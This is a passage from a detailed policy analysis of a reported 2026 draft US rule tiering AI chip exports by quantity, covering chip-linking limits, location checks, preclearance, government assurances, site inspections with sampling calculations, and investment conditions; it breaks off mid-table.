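In one possible design, the exporter would sign a list identifying every GPU in a purchase. Before two GPUs connected, each would prove its identity, and the firmware would refuse any GPU not on the list. If the buyer later obtained a licence for more chips, the exporter would sign a longer list. Another design would allow outside connections but slow all traffic leaving the group of GPUs. Users could still get answers from a model, but training across several groups would take too long to be worthwhile.

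How well either design works depends on where the limit is installed. The buyer controls the servers and can replace ordinary software on them. It could also write a program to pass data between groups over the normal network. Firmware that accepts only updates signed by the manufacturer would be much harder to remove, and a signed check like the one in Fleet Intelligence could confirm that it was still installed.

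Fleet Intelligence does not itself limit the linking of chips. Its program collects data on NVLink and the network, but Nvidia describes it as read-only, so it cannot change a server's settings. It might help an exporter notice that a group of chips had grown, but it could not prevent this. A dependable limit on linking was therefore much further from ordinary use than location checks when the draft circulated. Reuters reported that the recipient must *agree* to use the software, which leaves open whether a promise would have been enough.

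### The low-volume exception in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule also had an exemption for small buyers, License Exception Low Processing Performance, which allowed each recipient up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), the exception applied everywhere except in countries under a US arms embargo, and these orders did not count against a country's allocation. Its safeguards were a certification and notices to BIS rather than software on the chips. A yearly limit needs such paperwork because exporters cannot see what their competitors have sold to the same customer.

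One thousand GB300s have 60 million TPP, or 2.2 times the yearly limit. The comparison changes with the model of chip.

| GPU | Number allowed per year under the exception | TPP of 1,000, as a multiple of the yearly limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,681 | 0.6 |
| Blackwell | 672 | 1.5 |
| Blackwell Ultra (GB300) | 448 | 2.2 |
| Rubin | 192 | 5.2 |

The old limit was 448 GB300s per calendar year, and the draft's lowest tier covers more than twice that number. Because the old limit reset each January, a recipient could have taken 448 GB300s in December and another 448 a few weeks later, and passed 1,000 in the third calendar year. If the draft counted the chips at an installation, as Reuters' wording suggests, waiting for a new year would not have let a recipient exceed the tier's limit.

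The table also assumes that the draft counted all chips equally. Fudan University describes the ceiling as 1,000 GB300s or chips with equivalent computing capacity. On that reading, the ceiling would have been 2.2 times the yearly limit for every model. The Fudan analysis relies on press reports, so it doesn't settle how the draft counted chips.

The larger difference is in the conditions BIS set. The AI Diffusion Rule relied on documents and allowed only a small quantity. The draft, according to Reuters, would have allowed more GB300s at once but required technical control over them after the sale.

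### A laboratory, a start-up and a reseller

A university laboratory in Germany that buys two GB300 racks, or 144 GPUs, is probably the kind of buyer the exemption was meant for. It could accept monitoring and receive the racks without applying for a licence. But universities often connect new machines to older ones in a shared computing centre, and the software might prevent this. Researchers who study operating systems or networks also need to replace the low-level software that the exporter would want to lock. They could apply for a licence instead, if the simplified review did not impose the same conditions. The Fudan analysis also raises the political objection that US regulators could learn the location and status of servers even at research institutions in Europe and Asia.

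A start-up that buys 800 GB300s would also fall below the limit. If it wanted 400 more a year later and the limit applied to each order, the second purchase would qualify too, but the software would prevent the start-up from linking the two groups, so it could not train one model on all 1,200 chips. If the limit applied to each installation, the new total would put the start-up in the next tier. It would then need someone to unlock the original 800 chips, and no report describes whether or how this could happen.

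A start-up's age could also be an obstacle. The Fudan analysis predicts that exempt buyers would undergo the customer checks in existing BIS guidance, including proof of business activity before October 2022, which helps expose shell companies. A genuine company founded in 2024 could not provide that proof. It is not known whether the draft included this check.

A reseller with 40 customers who each want 50 chips needs 2,000 chips, which puts it over the 1,000-chip limit even though each customer is far below it. The AI Diffusion Rule avoided this problem by applying its limit to the recipient. The draft would have had to do something similar, or every distributor would have been placed in a higher tier. The exporter would still have had to monitor 40 sites through a reseller that might not want to reveal its customers.

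Some resellers would probably accept this. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, interviewed Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with customers in Malaysia. Exports to Malaysia have needed a licence since the November 2026 rule, and Rudometkin complained that honest, vetted customers now face another layer of time-consuming checks. But the company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval. The draft offers a similar exchange of monitoring for less paperwork, though Martin did not ask Rudometkin about a limit on linking.

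### Small orders as a route for diversion

The obvious objection to exempting small orders is that smugglers would use the exemption. They already work through intermediaries, and will choose the tier with the least scrutiny if they can. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Buying that many in orders of 999 chips would take only about 450 purchases over two years. The true number is very uncertain, because researchers must estimate it from the cases that investigators have discovered.

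The draft's conditions would have answered part of this objection. Without them, an exempt shipment could become untraceable once it left port. With location checks, a chip that responded from the wrong country, or stopped responding, would give investigators a lead. A working limit on linking would also make smuggled chips less valuable, because a smuggler could not combine twenty purchases of 500 chips into one cluster of 10,000. Each group of 500 could still run finished models or train smaller ones.

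But a smuggler would sign the agreement and then try to break it. Disconnecting the server stops simple monitoring software from reporting, but so do faults and power cuts at honest customers' sites. By the time an official has identified the cause, the chips may be in China. A chip that stopped working after losing contact would be a stronger deterrent, but that is a kill switch, which Nvidia rejects and the Chip Security Act would not require. CSET therefore expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs rather than end smuggling.

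Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. A company in Malaysia could keep 900 GB300s where it promised and rent them over the internet to a customer in China. Neither of the conditions that Reuters reports would prevent this.

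## Up to 100,000 chips: preclearance and government assurances

Buyers of more than 1,000 chips would have faced two further steps under the draft. Bloomberg reported that their projects would need preclearance before anyone could apply for an export licence, possibly with conditions such as disclosing the business model. Alper and Nellis reported that foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have to provide government-to-government assurances. A company can't give such an assurance itself, so it would have had to persuade its own government to make a promise to Washington, and the sale would have needed both governments to agree.

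None of the reporters explains how preclearance and the government assurance fit together. Officials would probably have looked for the assurance, among other things, before granting preclearance. BIS had already used this sequence in a programme for trusted data centres, created in October 2024. According to the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), officials reviewing a data centre under that programme consider whether its host country has given assurances about the safe and secure use of the technology. Fudan University also thinks preclearance drew on this programme. But the draft could equally have required the assurance later, as a condition of the licence.

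It is also unclear whether each tier keeps the requirements of the tiers below it. Alper and Nellis write that installations of up to 200,000 chips could "also" require visits, which suggests that the visits would come on top of the assurances. The exemption below 1,000 chips requires software that stops chips from linking. This requirement is very unlikely to have applied to larger purchases, because a buyer of 20,000 chips usually wants to link them in a cluster. The exporter's duty to monitor the chips could have continued, because monitoring does not prevent clustering.

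### What preclearance could reveal

Preclearance would have concerned a whole project, whereas an ordinary licence application concerns a shipment. A company's business model shows whether it will use the chips itself or rent them out, and to what kind of customer. Location checks can't reveal this, so preclearance might have covered a gap left by the exemption for small purchases.

Exporters already have reasons to ask such questions. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) lists warning signs from BIS's May 2025 guidance, including a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling for its chips and a cloud company that can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. The guidance recommends additional scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more. At 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the site's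 other power use, 10 megawatts is enough for about 4,000 GB300s.

The 2024 programme gives an idea of how much a US review can demand. An applicant must normally list its current and potential customers, disclose its dealings with blacklisted organisations, and describe its guards, network, suppliers and rules for staff access. It must also explain how much computing power each intended use requires. Fudan University expected preclearance to go further and cover the architecture of the models, which is more than the press reported. It objected that a cloud company would have to name its customers to get chips, and might lose their trust by doing so.

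A data centre that passes the 2024 review can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, whereas passing preclearance under the draft would only have allowed a buyer's exporter to apply for a licence.

### Certificates, trusted buyers, assurances and treaties

A government's assurance differs from other promises about how a buyer will use its chips in who makes it and in what the US government can do if someone breaks it.

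| Instrument | Who makes the promise | Whom it binds | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's certificate | The buyer | The buyer | Penalties and loss of access to US goods |
| Validated end-user status | The buyer, in return for a standing permission | The buyer | The same, and loss of the status |
| Government-to-government assurance | The buyer's government | That government | Refusal of further licences, or a diplomatic dispute |
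| Treaty | Both governments | Both states, under international law | Suspension of the treaty, or the remedies it provides |

A buyer's certificate is a signed statement about who will use the goods and for what. A front company can sign one as easily as an honest buyer. Morgan Lewis therefore warns that certificates are necessary but may not be enough when there are other signs of diversion. An exporter that ignores such signs can be liable. In July 2025, one exporter settled with BIS for $140 million over violations it had reason to know about.

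Validated end-user (VEU) status is a general authorisation that replaces individual licences for a named company, as BIS explains in the Federal Register (2025). The company must accept on-site reviews by US officials, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations, and a data centre must report twice a year on its chips, their use and its customers. A committee from the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce can grant the status only by unanimous vote but can remove it by majority vote, under BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*.

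Washington can withdraw the status even from a company that has kept its promises. In September 2025 BIS revoked the authorisations of several chip factories in China, including one owned by the Korean company SK hynix. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* describes the revocation as closing a loophole left by the previous administration and mentions no misconduct by the factories.

An assurance is a promise by the buyer's government, and its exact wording determines what counts as a breach. A government that promises that no chips will reach China breaks its promise if even one shipment is smuggled there, while a government that promises only to investigate and prosecute smuggling can keep its promise even if chips are smuggled. BIS can't fine a foreign government, so its main sanction would be to refuse or revoke licences, which would hurt companies in that country whether or not they had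 done anything wrong.

An assurance may be only a political commitment. A treaty binds both states under international law, and in the United States it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Other agreements fall between the two, and an administration can conclude them without that vote. BIS's annual report mentions trade agreements that require several countries to align their export controls with US controls and cooperate on enforcement. Such an agreement could easily include a promise about AI chips.

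### The agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

According to Alper and Nellis, the draft cited Saudi Arabia as a country that already had to provide assurances before buying advanced chips. Commerce also said it wanted to formalise the approach it took in its Gulf agreements. Those agreements are the best guide to how the requirement might have worked.

The United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to cooperate on AI in May 2025, when President Trump visited the Gulf. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman 2026) says the administration's policy of "compute diplomacy" took shape with that visit. Exports did not follow immediately. BIS first approved chips for projects that American companies, including Microsoft and Oracle, were running in the UAE, according to *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* (Hawkins). These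 approvals did not extend to Emirati companies. Microsoft's president said in early November that even Microsoft had to satisfy "very strict conditions".

On 19 November 2025, about six months after the president's visit, Commerce announced approvals for the Emirati AI company G42 and its Saudi counterpart Humain. The total was almost certainly the equivalent of up to 70,000 GB300s. In the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, "both companies" are approved for the equivalent of up to 35,000, which could mean a shared total. But Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, summarised an emailed version of the statement as 35,000 chips *each*, and Hawkins also gives the figure for each company.

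Each approval covered 2.1 billion TPP, or about 486 full racks, and would have fallen well within the draft's range of 1,000 to 100,000 chips. Commerce was already describing purchases as the "equivalent" of a number of GB300s three months before it sent the draft to other agencies, which makes it more likely that the draft also converted other chips to GB300s when counting them.

The security terms are known only in outline. The governments negotiated for months, partly about China, and their agreements included terms against diverting technology to foreign adversaries, people familiar with the agreements told Hawkins. Even with these government assurances, the licences depended on the buyers meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which neither Commerce nor Hawkins' sources described. The companies had also made promises about Huawei, the Chinese technology company. G42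 had promised to divest from it before G42's 2024 partnership with Microsoft, and Humain had publicly promised not to buy its equipment.

Commerce also said in its statement that BIS "is engaging" with the two companies on the requirements, which suggests that officials were still working out details when they announced the approvals. The six months may therefore understate how long it took before chips could be shipped. But these were the first agreements of their kind, and the countries' ties to China worried some officials in Washington, so an ally might have finished sooner.

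The arrangement for the UAE later became much looser. In July 2026 BIS lifted the licence requirement for AI chips going to the Emirati government, to G42 and its affiliate Core42, and to eight American companies and their subsidiaries in the country, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Other buyers there, including state-owned companies, still need a licence. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise, and they will have to reapply if they haven't become US companies by then. Saudi Arabia has no such status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

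### A purchase of 20,000 chips in an allied country

Suppose a Portuguese cloud company wanted 20,000 GB300s for a new data centre near Lisbon. The chips would fill 278 racks, and the GPUs alone could draw 28 megawatts. In March 2026 an exporter could normally have sold them without a licence. Under the draft, the sale would probably have followed the steps below, though the order of the first three is inferred from the 2024 programme.

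| Step | Who acts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the project and the business model to US officials | The buyer, perhaps with the exporter | None known |
| 2. Give assurances to Washington | The Portuguese government, with Commerce and the State Department | None known |
| 3. Grant preclearance | Commerce, perhaps with other departments | None known |
| 4. Apply for an export licence | The exporter | None |
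| 5. Decide on the licence | BIS, with other departments | 90 days, with exceptions |
| 6. Ship the chips and meet the licence conditions | The exporter and the buyer | Set by the licence |

The project could stall first in Portugal, where the company would have to find a ministry willing to take responsibility for it. That ministry would have to check whether Portuguese law allows it to do what the US government wants. The ministry may have no power to inspect a private data centre or to stop a cloud company from renting chips to a foreign customer. It might also hesitate to vouch for one company when a competitor could soon ask for the same thing.

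The second step could then stall in negotiations between the two governments. If Portugal had already given an assurance covering all buyers, the company could rely on it and save months. If not, the first Portuguese buyer would have to wait for officials to negotiate an agreement that later buyers could use. No report makes clear whether the draft required an assurance for each purchase or one for each country.

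The licence decision is the only step with a known timetable. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it. BIS has nine days for an initial review. It may then refer the application to other departments, which have 30 days to give a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee of officials and, if necessary, to a more senior one. BIS must decide the application or refer it to the president within 90 days, but some periods don't count towards that limit, such as the time the applicant takes to answer a question.

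The 90-day limit starts when BIS receives a licence application. Preclearance would have come before the application, so it would have had no deadline unless the draft set a separate one. BIS can set such a deadline, as it did in its July 2026 rule, which gives the commerce secretary 30 days to decide whether to add a company to the list of approved buyers in the UAE.

The Portuguese company would meanwhile need to keep its site, power contract and financing in place. If the assurance took as long as the Gulf approvals and the licence then took two months, the chips could ship about eight months after the company first approached its government. With a general assurance already in force, the wait might be closer to three or four months. Both figures are illustrative, and the second depends on how quickly BIS works.

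### How long BIS takes

According to its annual report, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, taking an average of 62 days. The average was 38 days in fiscal 2023. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited both averages in a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) and blamed the bureau's current leadership. But the average was already 60 days in 2024, according to the same report, so nearly all of the increase came before the Trump administration took office.

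That average probably understates current waits, because it excludes applications that BIS hasn't finished processing. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) describes applications that had been pending for one to two years, though its members trade with China, and exports there face stricter reviews.

CSIS surveyed US technology exporters between January and March 2026, while the draft was circulating. Fifty-six percent reported average review times of more than 180 days, and only 22 percent reported times within the legal limit. CSIS received just 31 substantive responses, mostly from large semiconductor companies reached through industry associations that want faster licensing. China again accounts for part of the delay. The median reported time was 210 days for companies that named China as a main market and 135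 days for the others, but there were only seven of those.

The most relevant figure for a buyer in Portugal comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. Bloomberg reported the figure in April 2026 in an article that TTNews republished as *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. A person familiar with BIS's operations responded that chips for allied countries need a licence only if they could be used in missiles or the buyer is on a blacklist. If so, the 76-day average comes from unusually difficult cases, and a routine sale to an ally might have gone faster. But the draft would have required licence applications for many routine sales.

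BIS would have had fewer experienced people to handle them. The same article reports that the bureau's workforce had shrunk by 101 employees, or 19 percent, since 2024. At least 15 licensing officers had left, as had the director responsible for semiconductor licences. Several people told the reporters that the office for working with allied governments on export controls was vacant. That office would have been an obvious choice to negotiate assurances.

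Senior officials had also taken more control of licensing decisions. Several people familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, insisted on the power to review and veto nearly every licence, and that Lutnick often wanted the final word. The person familiar with BIS's operations called the account of Lutnick's involvement false and denied that tighter control had caused a backlog. This person said fewer licences were processed partly because of a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. BIS planned to add 100 employees by July 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement rather than licensing.

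A bipartisan bill in Congress to address the delays would direct BIS to decide licence applications within 90 days and would order an audit of its reviews, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. A faster licence decision would have helped the Portuguese company only after its government and Washington had agreed.

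### A private purchase and two governments

The main objection to government assurances is that they make a company's purchase depend on relations between states. The Portuguese company could have honest customers and excellent security and still have to wait because of a tariff dispute between the two governments that it could do nothing to settle. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Alper and Nellis that the draft could help to prevent diversion to China, but that its worldwide reach raised concerns about using the controls as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security".

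The administration's record partly supports this worry. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, write that it has begun to use export controls as a bargaining chip. Their example is a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, which BIS issued in September 2025 and suspended about a month later, after trade talks with China. China is a rival, so this doesn't prove that Washington would treat Portugal the same way. But Washington suspended a security rule as part of a trade deal, so it could also delay an assurance to get one.

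Supporters of assurances can reply that only a government can enforce promises on its own territory. BIS can fine a foreign company or cut off its supplies, but only Portuguese police and customs officers can search a warehouse in Lisbon or seize a container in the port. A company's signature is also of little use if the company is involved in the smuggling. BIS's annual report describes an indictment from March 2026 that accuses three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. If the charges are true, certificates from those buyers would have been worthless, but a local government that had promised to investigate could have raided their premises.

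The reply is persuasive where smuggling is common and the local authorities are capable but have had little reason to act. It is weaker for a country that already enforces its own export controls and cooperates with Washington, since another promise would change little. It is also a better argument for a general agreement with each country than for a new assurance with each purchase. Portugal's police have the same powers whichever company owns the chips, and a standing agreement would give Washington fewer chances to hold up individual sales.

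## Up to 200,000 chips: visits by US officials

For larger purchases, the draft included visits to check a buyer's promises. Alper and Nellis report that a site with as many as 200,000 chips "could" need a visit from US export control officials. Bloomberg listed site visits among the conditions that officials might attach to any cluster above the smallest tier. Capacity's *Washington* (2026), a trade press article from the following day, describes the visits as Bloomberg does but names no source of its own.

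In both accounts, the visit is a possible condition. Alper and Nellis wrote that buyers "would" need to provide government assurances but that installations "could" require visits. This suggests that the draft let officials decide whether to require a visit, but the wording isn't conclusive, because reporters also write "could" about rules that may still change.

Reuters and Bloomberg differ on how many chips a buyer would have needed for visits to start. Reuters gives an upper limit of 200,000 chips but no lower one. Its preceding sentence covers buyers of up to 100,000 chips, which suggests that visits would have started above that number. Bloomberg reports that they would have started at 1,000. Both would be right if officials could demand a visit anywhere above 1,000 chips but expected to do so mainly at the largest sites, though this is a guess. It is therefore unclear whether the Portuguese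 company with 20,000 GB300s would have had to admit inspectors.

### How BIS checks buyers abroad

BIS already visits foreign buyers in what it calls end-use checks. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), published in May, describes the procedure. Specialists search shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky shipments and choose whom to visit. Export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, make most of the visits. Two special agents based in the United States travel to countries outside the officers' areas.

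A pre-licence check establishes that the buyer is genuine before the goods leave the United States. In a post-shipment verification, an officer confirms after delivery that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as agreed. No report makes clear which kind the draft refers to. An inspector could confirm before shipment that a data centre has a building, a power supply and a real owner, but only a visit after delivery could confirm that it has the chips.

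The officer recommends a rating of "favourable" if the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" if there are signs of a violation, or "unverified" if the officer could not complete the check. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS made 676 checks relating mainly to Russia or Belarus, and rated 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. In most of the failed checks, therefore, officers could not find the company or the goods, or could not get in. A data centre with 150,000 chips is hard to hide, so an unverified rating there would usually mean that someone had refused access.

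### Consent and refusal

US officials have no right to inspect a building in another country without its government's consent. BIS therefore arranges the visit through the US embassy and notifies the foreign government, the company or both beforehand, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare.

US officials cannot force a foreign country to admit them, but the US can restrict exports to the company they wanted to check. BIS keeps an Unverified List of foreign companies whose legitimacy it has been unable to confirm for reasons outside US control. These reasons include a host government's refusal to allow a check, according to JD Supra. Once a company is listed, exporters can no longer use licence exceptions to supply it and need a special statement for every shipment, according to Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*.

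FinIntegrity's *Unverified and Unsure* (2024) gives the timetable. BIS can list a company 60 days after requesting a check. If officials still can't complete the check after another 60 days, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence for US goods they could otherwise buy freely. Since October 2022 this second deadline has applied when the host government blocks the visit, so a company can lose its supplies because of its own government's decision. It is hard to tell how often this happens because, as Torres Trade Law points out, BIS did not publish which companies it had listed for that reason when it introduced the policy.

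These penalties affect future purchases but not the chips already delivered. They would still matter to a cloud company that expects to buy the next generation of GPUs in a year or two.

A buyer can also agree to inspections in advance. The programme for trusted buyers requires this agreement in writing, according to BIS's *Validated End User Program FAQs*. But a company's consent does not bind its government. If the draft combined assurances with visits, the assurance would have been an obvious place for the government to consent to them, though no report mentions such a clause.

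### Checks and officers in numbers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its annual report. All but 54 took place after shipment. Officers posted abroad made about 88 percent of the checks.

There were 11 such officers in July 2025, when members of Congress proposed raising the number to at least 20. Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) reports that individual officers often cover several countries and that dozens of countries have none. If 11 officers made 88 percent of the year's checks, they averaged nearly 150 each, or about three a week, which leaves little time for more than a short visit per check.

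The staff appears to have grown since then. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told a House committee in July that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and wanted 65. Kessler did not say whether BIS had filled all 25 posts or whether all of them were for export control officers. Kessler added that enforcement staff already had more cases and leads than they could handle.

If the draft meant visits only for purchases above 100,000 GB300s, these officials would have made a handful of long inspections each year, because few companies can afford that many chips. Under the other reading, they could have inspected every project above 1,000 chips, which would have covered far more sites and forced them to choose among them.

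BIS has not always followed through on the checks it approves. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June, examined 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Of these, 99 were still open long after BIS should have closed them, and in 23 of those 99 nobody had made the visit. BIS managers learned of this only from the auditors, partly because their case management software can't alert them to overdue checks. In 13 other cases, staff had not added companies with bad results to an internal watch list.

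The May audit also criticised how staff chose whom to visit, since none of the specialists had done a risk assessment. The auditors wanted BIS to work out how many risky shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that officers would rush to meet a fixed number. Large AI data centres would at least have been easy to choose, because each would already have had a file from its preclearance.

### What an inspector can see in a data centre

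Before a check, BIS specialists try to obtain the licence and its conditions, the invoice or purchase order, the shipping documents and pictures of the product. If the exporter also supplies a list of serial numbers, the inspector can compare it with the labels on the equipment. Labels are easy to copy, so it would be safer to verify the chips' identities with the signed certificates that Nvidia's newer GPUs carry.

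The inspector can also see from the cables and network switches whether the racks form one cluster or several, and whether fast links lead to another building. This could matter for a threshold that depends on the size of an installation. But technicians can change the cabling, and much of a network's layout depends on software settings, which the inspector would have to ask the operator to display.

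Electricity use offers a rougher check. The GPUs at a site with 150,000 GB300s can draw up to 210 megawatts. An inspector would notice if half of them were missing, because the site could never come close to that figure. If 1 percent were missing, power use would fall by only about 2 megawatts, too little to distinguish from ordinary changes in workload.

A visit, like a location check, does not show who is renting the chips over the internet. Customer contracts and operating logs might reveal this, but the operator keeps those records, and the customer named in them may be a front. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) later dealt with remote use through a separate licence requirement and checks on customers.

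A visit also shows only what is happening that day. An owner could ship chips away a week later, or lend the cluster to a barred customer for two months and bring the usual tenants back before the next inspection. Daily location checks would help detect the missing chips, but not the barred customer.

### Checking 300 chips out of 150,000

Nobody can examine 150,000 chips by hand in a few days, but an inspector can learn a good deal from a random sample. Suppose that 1 percent of the chips, or 1,500, have disappeared. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is present is 0.99, and the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all present is about 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip, the inspector needs

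0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

A sample of 299 is therefore enough. The number needed depends much more on the share of chips missing than on the size of the site, which makes almost no difference. At a data centre with 15,000 chips, of which 1 percent were missing, the inspector would still need to check 296.

| Chips missing out of 150,000 | Share | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
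|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 10 percent | about 30 |
| 1,500 | 1 percent | about 300 |
| 150 | 0.1 percent | about 3,000 |
| 72 (one full rack) | 0.05 percent | about 6,100 |

The calculation assumes that the inspector has a complete list of the chips and draws the sample from it at random. The site would have about 2,083 racks, and 300 random chips would be spread over some 280 of them. Checking all 72 chips in each of five racks would be quicker and would cover 360 chips. But if the owner had sold 21 entire racks, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that the five included one of them. An owner who chose the racks for the inspector could reduce that chance to zero.

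It also assumes that the inspector recognises every missing chip. If a dummy with a copied label fooled the inspector half the time, the sample would have to double to about 600. The owner must also be unable to move chips during the inspection, so the inspector should reveal the sample only on the spot and check it quickly. At five minutes a chip, 300 chips would take one person 25 hours.

If all 300 sampled chips are present, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than 1 percent of the site's chips are missing, but 1 percent of this site is 1,500 GB300s, more than the upper limit of the draft's lowest tier. A missing chip does not prove diversion, because chips break and a site this large will always have some away for repair. The inspector would have to check each missing chip against the repair records.

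### Sovereignty and commercial secrets

Fudan University raised the sharpest objections to visits. It expected US officials to enter foreign data centres, inspect the servers and review operating logs, and argued that this would challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security. It said data centres in Europe and Southeast Asia would come to resemble a US "enclave". It gave the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s. US officials could have scrutinised every site Nscale built in Europe for this purpose.

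Capacity adds that several governments are paying for national AI infrastructure to depend less on foreign technology. Inspections by a foreign government would be an awkward condition for such a project, even if the inspectors found nothing wrong.

The word "enclave" is too strong. An officer making an end-use check can look, ask questions and write a report, but cannot give orders to the operator, and the host government can refuse the visit. BIS made checks in 73 countries in a single year, so many governments evidently tolerate them. But a government that refuses could lose access to the leading AI chips, and there are few other suppliers, so it is less free to refuse than the word "consent" implies.

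Confidentiality is a more practical worry. Logs and contracts can reveal who a cloud company's customers are, how much they buy and when they are training a new model. Some of the officials who carry out end-use checks for BIS work for the International Trade Administration (ITA), the part of the Commerce Department that promotes US exports. In a review concerned with firearms, GAO found that the two agencies had no guidance on separating duties that might conflict, and that BIS could not be sure these checks were impartial. In March 2026, ITA began inviting US companies to offer complete AI packages for sale abroad. A European cloud company could reasonably object to showing its customer records to an official whose colleagues were helping its American competitors.

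The case for visits is that an inspector can ask to see a particular rack and check that it is there. Nobody can establish this from a distance, because documents can be false and a chip's owner can disconnect monitoring software. Faking the racks convincingly when inspectors choose them at random is expensive and involves many people, any of whom might talk. For a purchase worth billions of dollars, a few days of inspection are also a small burden compared with the months that preclearance might take.

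Rules on what inspectors may look at could settle part of the dispute. Officers who were accompanied by host-country officials and had promised confidentiality could count chips and check their identities without opening any logs. This would protect most commercial secrets, but the officers would not see the records most likely to show that a barred company was renting the chips, which are also the records cloud companies most want to protect. At a large, well-known data centre, such renting is probably a greater risk than smuggling.

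## More than 200,000 chips: the buyer's government and matching investment

For the largest purchases, the draft would have added investment to the promises and inspections required in the lower tiers. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the host country's government would have to take part, and that Washington would approve such exports only for allies that made strict security promises and matching investments in American AI. Alper and Nellis describe a looser condition. In the document they saw, officials were considering requiring foreign nations either to invest in US AI data centres or to give security guarantees in return for 200,000 chips or more. Freifeld also described these as alternatives eight days later, when reporting the draft's withdrawal.

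### Investment "and" security, or one of the two

The conjunction decides the outcome for any government that can offer only one of the two things.

| What the buyer's side offers | If the draft said "and" | If the draft said "or" |
|---|---|---|
| Security guarantees and investment | Eligible | Eligible |
| Security guarantees only | Refused | Eligible |
| Investment only | Refused | Eligible |
| Neither | Refused | Refused |

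Requiring both conditions would have excluded an ally with excellent customs enforcement but no money to invest. If either had been enough, a rich state with close ties to China could have qualified by investing. The "or" could also mean that officials would have chosen what to require for each project. Buyers could not then have known in advance what they needed for approval, and Washington would have been in its strongest bargaining position.

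A literal "or" fits badly with the tier below, where foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips already had to provide government assurances. If a buyer of 250,000 chips could have invested instead of providing security guarantees, the draft would have been laxer about security for the larger purchase. The tiers would be consistent if the conditions accumulated, so that the assurances still applied in the top tier and the choice was between investment and some stronger guarantee. In that case, the two news organisations disagree only about whether a buyer could avoid investing.

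The Gulf agreements, which Commerce named as its model, suggest that the rule would require both investment and security terms. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both agreed to invest in the United States, as Alper and Nellis note, and both accepted security terms. The evidence that either would be enough is that Reuters, which reported "or", had a document, whereas Bloomberg relied on people describing one. Perhaps officials expected investment from nearly everyone and wanted the freedom to waive it.

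The investment requirement would have changed the host government's role. A government can give one assurance about chip security that covers every buyer on its territory, at little cost beyond enforcement, but an investment is tied to a particular deal and someone has to fund it. Reuters writes of foreign nations investing. Tom's Hardware implies that the purchaser would pay, since it contrasts the draft with the AI Diffusion Rule, which never required purchasers of American hardware to invest in US AI infrastructure. The distinction hardly matters for the UAE, whose state funds invest all over the world, but a French government would have to ask parliament for the money or persuade private companies to invest.

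### One company in one country

Bloomberg put the threshold at more than 200,000 GB300s owned by one company in one country. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware*, which summarises Bloomberg's story, refers to chips operated by one company, while Alper and Nellis refer to chips exported. Under Bloomberg's version, which is the most precise description of any tier, the rule would have counted a company's chips by country rather than by order or site.

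Fudan University gives the example of Nscale's plan to supply Microsoft with about 200,000 GB300s, which at first appears to fall in the top tier. Nscale (2025) gave the numbers for each site.

| Site | GB300s | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 104,000 | No export, so no export licence |
| Narvik, Norway | 52,000 | Below 100,000 |
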